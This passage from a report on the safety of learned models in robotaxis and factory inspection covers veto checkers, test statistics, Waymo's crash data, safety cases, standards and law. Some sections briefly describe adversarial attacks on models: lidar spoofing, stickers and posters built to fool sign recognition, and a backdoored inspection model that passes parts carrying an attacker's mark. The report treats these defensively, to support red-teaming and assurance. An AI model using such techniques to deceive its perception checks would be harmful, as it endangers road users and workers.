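Comparing sensors is another way to detect errors. A car with three sensors can follow the majority, so a ghost in one of them has no effect. But as with two sensors, most of the benefit is lost if the sensors miss objects for the same reasons. Following the majority also doesn't help if an object like the altered traffic cone fools most of the sensors.

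### A simple checker that can overrule the model

Engineers can also let a complex model propose each action and a much simpler program veto it. For a car, the checker might allow the model to continue only while:

gap ahead > v · t + v² / (2b) + m

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before it brakes, b is its braking strength and m is a margin. At 60 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 28 metres plus the margin to stop. If the gap is smaller, the checker brakes, whatever the model proposes.

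Formal verification works much better on such a checker than on a vision model, because the checker has a few inputs with a clear physical meaning and engineers can state exactly what it should do. The checker also has to step in while braking can still prevent the collision.

However, the rule above treats everything ahead as stationary, so the car would brake whenever it followed a moving lorry at 20 metres. If the lorry travels at the same speed and brakes no harder than the car, a gap of 8 metres plus the margin is enough. To permit this shorter gap, the checker has to estimate the lorry's speed and assume a limit on its braking. Each such refinement prevents unnecessary braking but adds an estimate or assumption that can be wrong.

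The proof also doesn't cover the measurements that the rule uses. When a spoofing attack hid a mock car from a development vehicle's lidar, even a perfect checker using the same lidar would have calculated that the road was clear. A separate sensor, such as radar, would make the checker more useful. Factories have an advantage because a light curtain detects that something has crossed a line without needing to recognise it.

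People can also weaken a safeguard to avoid false alarms, as Uber did when it delayed hard braking in its test car. Reducing false alarms can therefore improve safety as well as save time.

### When a person decides

Human review works best when the machine can wait. A factory can set a doubtful part aside until someone checks it, but a car at 110 km/h covers 92 metres in three seconds. A remote assistant can help a car that has already stopped, but can't react in time to prevent a collision that is a second away.

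People also make mistakes, as when a remote assistant wrongly told a stopped Waymo car that a school bus wasn't signalling. When such a mistake would be dangerous, a maker could keep a simple rule in force even after a person has reviewed the situation. For example, a car that has detected a stop arm could require a second opinion before it moves.

Reviewers may also become careless if nearly every alarm is false. On the electronics line, about 99% of the flagged solder joints were fine. A factory can measure how often its reviewers miss defects by mixing known bad parts into their work, and it can test a camera the same way.

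### When stopping is dangerous

The usual safe fallback after an alarm is to stop, but stopping can also be dangerous. Suppose a car stops in a live motorway lane just past a bend, and a driver approaching at 110 km/h first sees it from 90 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the approaching car travels 46 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 44 metres, it hits the stopped car at about 64 km/h.

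Let q be the share of alarms that are genuine, h the chance of a crash if the car continues after a genuine alarm, and r the chance of a crash caused by stopping. If continuing after a false alarm adds no risk and all crashes are equally severe, stopping is safer when:

q · h > r

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 alarm in 200 is genuine and that ignoring a genuine alarm leads to a crash 10% of the time. Ignoring an alarm then leads to a crash 1 time in 2,000 on average. If stopping in a motorway lane causes a crash 1 time in 1,000, stopping there is twice as dangerous as ignoring the alarm. If stopping on a quiet street causes a crash 1 time in 100,000, stopping there is 50 times safer than ignoring it. The car's response to the same alarm should therefore depend on where it is.

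A car on a motorway could slow down and pull onto the shoulder, or continue to the next exit. To do either, it needs to find the lane markings and other traffic, perhaps with the same sensors that caused the alarm. Makers can reserve a separate camera or radar for this. They also have to check that moving is safe, since the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while it was trying to clear the lane. When fog affects a whole city, every car in a fleet may trigger the same fallback at once, and the parked cars could block an ambulance even if each one stopped safely.

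Stopping can be dangerous in factories too. A robot that freezes while pressing someone against a conveyor may keep crushing them, so workers need a way to release the arm. A chemical reactor may overheat if a shutdown also stops its cooling pump, so its safe fallback might be to shut off the feed and keep the coolant running.

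## How much testing shows that a system is safe

To choose between these measures, a maker needs to know how often the machine errs, which it can estimate by running the machine and counting the errors. A long test without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but only if later use resembles the test. Under attack it may not, because an attacker looks for inputs that the test left out.

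### The zero-failure rule

Let r be the chance that a system fails in one unit of use, such as a mile of driving or one defective part to inspect. If the units are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Once that chance drops to 5%, a system with failure rate r would probably have failed already, so engineers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower:

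(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this rule to US road deaths. Human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is safer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

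A factory can test an inspection model by mixing known bad parts, called seeded defects, into production. To show that the model catches at least 99% of defects, the factory sets r to 0.01 in the exact formula, and the model must then catch 299 seeded defects in a row.

Each failure during the test makes it longer:

| Failures during the test | Miles to show fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Seeded defects to show 99% detection |
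| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million | 299 |
| 1 | 435 million | 473 |
| 2 | 578 million | 628 |

Measuring a rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a fleet were as deadly as human drivers, estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. A safer fleet would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer.

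### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the test conditions match later use, that the trials are independent and that the system doesn't change. If the 299 seeded defects are 30 scratched parts photographed about ten times each, the factory may have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to almost 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a Bayesian method for tests that may be correlated.

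Testing done before a software update cannot reveal errors that the update introduces. Waymo's cars had driven millions of miles before a new release made them move off in front of school buses. Test results are also weaker evidence when the product changes. A system that has caught 299 scratches on steel may not catch scratches on glass.

Conditions also differ between cities. Waymo reports that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The rates for its own cars vary less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its cars' rate is therefore lower than the human rate by between 65% (Los Angeles) and 90% (San Francisco), and neither figure reliably predicts the difference in a new city.

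A post on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that the assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation. It argues that a company's claim is certainly too optimistic if the company's evidence wouldn't support it even under ideal assumptions.

### Giving old evidence partial credit

After a change, companies often either count all their earlier evidence or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a middle way for vehicles that move to a new area. In a simplified version, each old mile counts as a fraction w of a new one:

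limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / (w · old miles + new miles)

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles in its old cities and 5 million in a new one, all without a failure. Full credit for the old miles gives an upper limit of 2.9 failures per 100 million miles, and no credit gives 60. If each old mile counts as a fifth of a new one (w = 0.2), the limit is 12. The result depends heavily on w, which engineers have to justify by arguing how similar the roads are.

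The paper combines this weighting with conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods start from a belief held before the test, called a prior, and update it with the results. In the conservative version, assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, and the calculation fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. Say they believe with probability θ that the failure rate is at most a, which is below the target r. The worst case puts the rate at exactly a if they are right and just above r if they are wrong. After n failure-free miles, their confidence that the rate meets the target is at least:

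θ · e^(−a·n) / (θ · e^(−a·n) + (1 − θ) · e^(−r·n))

If the target is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, assessors who start out 90% sure that the car is ten times better than that need 76 million miles of driving, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% confidence that it meets the target. If they start out only 50% sure, they need 300 million. Prior knowledge can therefore replace most of the driving, but only if solid evidence, such as an analysis of the design, justifies the 90%.

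A company can also expand a fleet in stages, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls "confidence bootstrapping". At each stage, the company needs evidence only about the near future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a fleet with 10 million failure-free miles has a 91% chance of completing the next million without a failure, but only a 50% chance of completing the next 10 million.

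Insurers face the same problem when they price cover for a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) combines a city's own crash rate with the average of four cities. Phoenix's own record gets a weight of 0.46, and Austin's, which is much shorter, gets 0.12. For Miami, before any local driving, the model predicts 0.68 reported crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 11.3. That interval is too wide to set a price, and the central estimate is suspiciously low, since the four cities had between 2.9 and 10.2.

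### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any robotaxi company. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its benchmark for human drivers is based on police-reported crashes and passenger-vehicle mileage in the same counties. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
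| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals include only chance variation in Waymo's count, not uncertainty in the human rate. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison.

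In a small sample, a large percentage reduction in crashes can occur by chance. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

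The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

Insurance claims give a similar result. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, 92% fewer than for human drivers over the same distance. With only two claims, the true reduction could be from about 71% to 99%.

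### Objections to the comparison

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, so there is nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 167 driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of these crashes and in 44% of those where the vehicle had a passenger, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

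Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The airbag figures are a good answer, because they show the same 82% reduction. But the objection still partly applies to the injury figures. If passengers in every car raised Waymo's injury crashes in proportion to Jang's figures, the count would rise from 183 to about 285, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 72%.

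Another objection is that people don't report all their crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in the injury rate would be 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments in this way.

The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on today's traffic, which includes both. The Swiss Re study still found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than newer human-driven cars. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, accepts human drivers as a starting point but says an expanding fleet has "gotta be magnitudes safer".

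Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, and that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. This counts against some critics' suspicion that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. Waymo's advantage is still smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

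Reimer's other objection, that the software keeps changing, is harder to answer. Waymo pools all its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to compare, and it points out that recent miles dominate the total. But if its latest release had driven 10 million miles with twice the usual injury rate, that would add only about 7 crashes to the 183 and lower the overall reduction from 82.1% to 81.4%. The pooled record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the latest release, though it is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers on city streets.

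Outsiders can't make the same comparison for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The federal crash reports are also easy to misread. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other party's was, and attributes the difference to fleets towing any car that can't continue by itself. Counting tows would therefore make robotaxi crashes look worse than they were.

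### Fewer crashes, but the same mistake again

In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways because they kept entering construction zones. The state's warning of an "imminent hazard" and Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes can both be right. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and even if it had included them, the reported entries would not have appeared in the crash figures because none led to a collision.

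Even a comparison that included freeways could hide such an error. In an invented example, a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 67 injury crashes, where human drivers would have 377. It also encounters 1,000 closures, enters 20 of them and hits a worker once. This raises the total to 68 crashes, but the reduction still rounds to 82%. If human drivers enter only one closure in 10,000 and are equally likely to hit someone once inside, the fleet is 200 times as dangerous to the road crew. An average over all miles can't show this, because so few of those miles are near closures.

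After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, warned against "overreactions caused by a single viral video". His warning is fair for one odd incident, but it doesn't apply to an error that keeps happening.

Waymo could provide more relevant evidence by counting road closures instead of miles. By the zero-failure rule, handling 3,000 closures correctly in a row would show that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. It could collect this evidence with trained staff behind the wheel, as long as the closures varied in layout and the software stayed the same.

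### Testing against an attacker

The zero-failure rule assumes that the situations a car meets in traffic do not depend on the model's weaknesses, but an attacker chooses an input because the model fails on it. Suppose one camera image in a trillion happens to contain a pattern that makes a car misread a sign. A fleet that records ten images a second per car at 25 mph collects about 400 billion images in 275 million miles, so it will probably never encounter the pattern. An attacker who prints the pattern on a poster can show it to every passing car. Similarly, an inspection model with a backdoor could catch all 299 seeded defects and still pass any cracked part that carries the attacker's mark.

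Makers can instead hire a red team, a group that tries to break the system as an attacker would. Its results mean little unless the maker states what the team was allowed to do. For a car, the limits might be one printed patch covering at most 5% of a sign, no access to the model's weights, 10,000 queries and a month of work. If the team finds nothing, the maker knows only that this team failed within these limits. The maker can't turn that into a probability of attack and must repeat the test when better methods appear. A certified defence gives a stronger result, but usually under much tighter limits on the attack.

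Search can also find unforeseen conditions. In a driving simulator, a program might vary a pedestrian's speed, the moment they step out and the height of the sun. It records how close the car comes to the pedestrian, then changes the settings to make the gap smaller. A few hundred runs can find a crash that random settings would produce once in a million runs.

The method that Hu and colleagues used on the fuel-cell model applies the same idea to a factory. It first estimates which sensor readings are common and picks starting points among them where the model seems fragile. An optimiser then looks for the smallest physically possible change that shifts the forecast by more than a set amount. The method needs only the model's outputs, so a factory could test a model it has bought without seeing its code.

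A search exaggerates how often failures happen, because it looks for them. If 50 of 1,000 simulated runs end in a crash, the crash rate in traffic isn't 5%. Testers can correct for this if they know how much more often the search picked each situation than it occurs on the road:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ · pᵢ/qᵢ

N is the number of runs, fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is how often its situation occurs in traffic, and qᵢ is how often the search picked it. If the search picked all 50 crash situations 1,000 times as often as they occur in traffic, the estimate falls to 5 in 100,000. This correction isn't possible for attacks, because nobody knows how often attackers will act.

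### Does simulation match the road?

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This fits with Waymo's low rate of serious crashes on the road, but it doesn't test the simulator's accuracy, because nobody can rerun those crashes in real traffic. The reconstructions also contain only situations in which human drivers failed, so they would not reveal an error peculiar to robotaxis, such as moving off to make way for a school bus that is still loading.

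To test a simulator properly, a company could publish the crash rate the simulator predicts for a new city before the service opens, then compare it with the real rate a year later. There seems to be no public comparison of this kind for robotaxis.

The closest evidence is Blakely's study of factory monitoring, in which the simulator predicted the ranking of detectors more accurately than their detection rates. If driving simulators behave similarly, a company can use them to choose between two software versions, but it still needs road data to estimate how often cars running the chosen version will crash.

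## Safety cases, standards and law

A safety case is a written argument that a system will perform as well in use as it did in tests, which test results alone do not show. Standards set out what the argument should cover, and the law determines who has to make it and what happens after a failure. Most standards deal with either accidents or attacks, although a learned model can make the same error in both.

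### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim might be that a car stops for stop signs, and the evidence might be a report of road tests. In the argument, engineers explain why good results in those tests make the claim likely, and which assumptions have to hold. They split a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence.

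Here are two invented sketches, one for the road and one for a factory:

| | Work-zone detector in a robotaxi | Camera that inspects brake parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The car enters at most 1 in 1,000 closed lanes | At most 1 in 100 defective parts escapes |
| Context | Approved freeways, one software release | One product, fixed lamps and camera |
| Argument | The car knows of most closures in advance, detects the others in time and gives them priority over lesser hazards | The model catches known defects, and production stays like the test |
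| Evidence | Records of announced closures, tests with unfamiliar cone layouts, simulations of the planner | 299 seeded defects caught in a row, a daily test with known bad parts, checks of the labels |
| Weakest step | Detecting closures that nobody announced | Assuming that future defects resemble the seeded ones |

Suppose road authorities announce 90% of closures in time and the model misses 1 closure in 100. If the misses are independent of the announcements, the car enters 1 closure in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01), as claimed. But the unannounced closures include emergencies, where the crew may have only a police car and a few cones. If the model misses 1 in 10 of the unannounced closures and none of the others, it still misses 1 in 100 overall, but the car enters all of those it misses, which is ten times the claimed limit. The maker should therefore test the detector separately on unannounced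 closures.

The safety case for the camera could fail even if the camera doesn't change. If a new tool causes a type of crack that the model never catches, and such cracks make up 2% of all defects, detection falls from 99% to 97% and the number of missed defects roughly triples. The daily test uses old defects, so the problem would come to light only through a check of parts the camera had passed or a customer's complaint.

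A safety case can also miss real dangers if the people writing it assume the system is safe. In 2006, a fire on a British Nimrod patrol aircraft killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, so they looked for evidence to confirm this and missed the danger. A robotaxi company with millions of miles driven safely could easily make the same mistake.

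### AMLAS and a stop-sign detector

Researchers at the University of York designed AMLAS, a method for the part of a safety case that deals with a learned model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the original version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector.

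The method has six stages. Engineers first define what the whole car needs from the model, then turn those needs into numbers they can test. They justify their choice of data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and then how they trained the model. They verify the model on data not used in training. Finally, they check that it still meets the car's needs once it is installed. A failure at any stage can send them back to an earlier one.

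In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, report false signs in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues translate these requirements into a single test score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its bounding boxes fit the signs.

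Translating the three needs into one score can go wrong. A model that finds the sign in 92% of frames, with no false detections and well-fitting boxes, can score 0.92 and pass the test but miss the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues accept that the maker has to show that the chosen score meets all three needs.

Even detecting signs in 95% of frames may not be enough. A detector could reach that rate by finding 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth, which the car would then drive past. The 1% limit on false signs is also too loose for a car that remembers every sign it detects, unless it waits for several detections before reacting.

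The detector must also reach the score in different amounts of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage and obstruction. The suggested values for these six features form 1,728 combinations, so even 100 images of each would take 172,800. The list includes damaged and partly covered signs but not patterns optimised to fool the model. A maker could therefore meet every requirement in the example without any evidence about adversarial stickers. AMLAS allows makers to add such a requirement if they think of it.

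AMLAS is mainly for models that engineers train on labelled examples and then install, rather than for generative models, so it is a poor fit for driving models and robots built on large language models. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole system and its surroundings in eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

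### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Its third edition added lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). It lists many topics that a safety case should address, so that a team doesn't overlook things like school buses or dirty sensors, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate. It also requires the company to keep measuring whether its claims hold on the road. In the work-zone case, each entry into a closed lane would count against the claim, even without a crash.

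The scope leaves out most of information security beyond a general security plan, but includes physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

To conform to the standard, a company needs a self-audit and an independent assessor, who may be one of its own employees. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the company receives no certificate and doesn't have to announce that it complies. Philip Koopman, the standard's main author, encourages companies to hire an outside firm. This seems wise, because an employee may hesitate to delay a launch, and outsiders can't check the result if they never see the safety case.

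### What each standard adds

Several other standards deal with particular causes of harm:

| Standard | Subject | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a car's electronics and software | A camera cable breaks |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a car that works as designed | Low sun hides a pedestrian |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Learned models in vehicles | The training images lack overturned lorries |
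| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on a vehicle's electronics | An intruder installs false software |
| IEC 61508 | Faults in safety equipment | A relay that should stop a machine sticks |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Learned models in or near safety functions | A camera model replaces a light curtain |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | A robot moves too fast near a worker |
| IEC 62443 | Attacks on industrial control systems | An intruder alters sensor readings |

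Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. A higher rating requires stricter development and testing. But a healthy camera and a correctly programmed network can still miss a pedestrian, and ISO 21448 covers that case. It sorts situations by whether the maker knows about them and whether the car handles them safely:

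| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | A standard row of cones that the car has passed in tests | A flooded fast road, once Waymo had found that its cars might not stop |
| Unknown | An untested layout of cones that the car would handle anyway | A school bus that is loading, before anyone noticed the new software's error |

Makers shrink the known unsafe area by repairing the car or restricting where it drives. They shrink the unknown unsafe area by searching for problems, and each discovery makes an unknown hazard a known one. They can't measure directly what remains, but an old statistical method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a rough idea:

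chance that the next situation is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of situations recorded so far and n₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 3,000 closures and 30 layouts appeared only once, about 1% of future closures will have a layout the fleet has never encountered. Many of these will be harmless. The estimate assumes that future closures arise in the same way as past ones, so it doesn't work when an attacker invents new situations.

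ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds requirements for learned models that the two older car standards lack, such as requirements for data and a safety argument for the model. ISO/SAE 21434 deals with deliberate attacks. Engineers estimate the harm an attack could do and judge its feasibility by the time, skill, knowledge and equipment it would take.

In factories, IEC 61508 sets four safety levels. At the second, SIL 2, equipment that works continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this through testing would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure under the zero-failure rule, or about 340 years on one machine. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of relays and chips, but they have no such figures for a model that might overlook a crouching worker.

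ISO/IEC TR 5469, a guidance report from 2024, places an AI technology in Class I if existing safety standards can cover it, Class II if extra measures can make up for what those standards miss, and Class III if no known measures can. One measure for Class II is a simple checker that limits what the model can do. ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that contains requirements.

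ISO 10218:2025, the main robot standard, now incorporates the rules for robots that share space with people and adds security requirements where an attack could affect safety. The standard suits robots with learned controllers, because a separate device can limit the arm's speed whatever the model does. Kube and colleagues argue that progress towards industrial robot models depends less on benchmark scores than on building such safety measures into systems that others can audit.

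### Between the safety team and the security team

A sticker covering part of a stop sign may fall between the safety and security standards for vehicles. ISO 21448 applies if a child put the sticker there for fun, because that is an unforeseen condition, but it leaves deliberate attacks to other standards. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, is about protecting a vehicle's electronics, and someone who designs a sticker to fool cars never touches the vehicle. A company's safety team and security team may therefore each expect the other to test the sticker.

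The IEC 62443 security standard leaves a similar gap in factories. A plant following the standard divides its network into zones, controls the connections between them and chooses a level of protection to match threats ranging from accidental misuse to well-funded attackers. These measures can keep an intruder away from the training files, but they don't stop an authorised labeller from marking deep cracks as minor. The quality department may not think of labels as a security matter.

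Safety and security standards also measure risk differently. Safety engineers use frequencies, while security engineers rate how feasible an attack is, so results such as "once in 10,000 closures" and "medium" can't be added together. A company could instead start from an error, such as missing a stop sign. Both teams would list every cause they can think of, accidental or deliberate, and then look for measures that work whatever the cause. For example, a map of known stop signs helps whether the car missed the sign because of fog, a fallen branch or a sticker.

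In December 2025, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principles apply to the computers that run factories, power plants and waterworks. They cover attacks that poison data or manipulate models, as well as models that become less accurate as a plant changes.

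The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear benefit, test and govern it, and keep people in charge with a way to switch it off or bypass it. They are especially doubtful about letting language models make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the model, so that the model doesn't need access to that network. An attacker who takes over the model then can't use it to operate a valve, though an operator could still act on its false advice. The guidance is voluntary, so it mainly helps plants that already take the problem seriously.

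### Recalls and permits in the United States

US federal law doesn't require approval before a company sells or runs a driverless car. The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, which include no test of whether it recognises a construction zone. If the company later finds a safety defect, it has five working days to report it. According to the report that NHTSA published, Waymo's safety board discussed its cars entering construction zones on 1 June 2026, asked for more information, and on 8 June decided on a recall. The company filed its first report on 12 June.

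In its reply, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminds Waymo that it must file eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly count how many vehicles have been repaired. By that measure, Waymo had finished by 29 June, but its cars were entering closed lanes again in October. Reports of how many closures the cars had passed and how many they had entered would have been more useful.

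States can decide which driverless cars may use their roads. In California, the DMV approves the operational design domain, and the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, approves the passenger service. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), the DMV approved an expansion to areas including San Diego and Sacramento on 21 November 2025. In January 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area.

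The domain that the DMV approved includes freeways, all speed limits, all times of day, and rain and fog, but not driverless operation in widespread snow or ice. It therefore includes freeway construction zones, and the permit did not prevent the cars from entering them in 2026. The permit did let the state act quickly, and the DMV barred the cars from freeways six days after the entries near Burlingame.

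### The UN rules

The UN has two new sets of rules for automated driving because countries belong to two agreements on vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of the 1958 agreement, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement, which lets each country keep its own method of certification. The matching text under that agreement is Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

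Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although news reports in June 2026 described the rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The global regulation needs separate rulemaking in each country, as Sidley explains. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that NHTSA has since given the UN working group a list of possible chapters for a further document, including safety cases and work zones.

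Under both texts, makers need an audited safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring after launch. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and may not keep learning on the road, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Makers must also show that their simulators are credible (UN News, 2026), which could produce some of the missing evidence on how well simulation predicts crashes.

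The rules rely on the manufacturer's safety argument rather than on fixed performance limits. This lets them cover situations that no official test includes, but two authorities could accept different evidence for the same claim. One might want a vehicle to handle 3,000 road closures correctly, while another might accept a simulation.

UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicle makers to have a cybersecurity management system, and the European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. Authorities can use it to ask how a maker deals with altered road signs, but it sets no limit on how often an adversarial patch may fool the model.

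### European law for machines and AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand outside influences, intended or unintended, including foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger. An outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether that term covers a model that learned before sale and no longer changes, so a maker might avoid outside assessment by freezing its model.

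The AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, resistance to errors and protection against adversarial inputs and data poisoning. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| System | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as safety components in water or power supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
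| AI in products that already have their own safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the countdown to the duties to start only once standards were available. The Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies can now plan, but the duties could begin before the standards are finished.

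The July regulation also took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. Cars were already in a similar position, because the EU regulates AI in vehicles through its vehicle approval rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A maker of AI-controlled machines should then need one assessment instead of two. But for about 18 months from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the detailed AI requirements.

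These duties probably won't apply to most inspection cameras. The July regulation narrows the term "safety component" to exclude systems used only for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". That is reasonable for a camera that looks for scratches on gas lighters. A camera that inspects brake parts is harder to classify. A defect it misses could kill someone, but the camera is neither part of the car nor a device that protects workers at the machine, so it may still fall outside the rules.

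Liability law covers part of this gap. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective brake can claim compensation without proving negligence. But compensation comes only after the injury, and a court may not find out why the camera passed the part.

### Who has to report what

Operators of driverless cars have to report far more of their errors than factories do. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the crash reports that the agency requires from named companies if the automated system was on at the time of the crash or within the 30 seconds before it. US factories report serious injuries to OSHA, whatever the cause.

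| Event | Driverless car | Factory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | Within 5 days | Within 8 hours |
| Serious injury | Within 5 days if anyone goes to hospital for treatment | Within 24 hours for a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye |
| Damage only | Within 5 days if an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing, monthly for most other crashes | No general duty |
| Dangerous error without contact | No crash report | No general duty |
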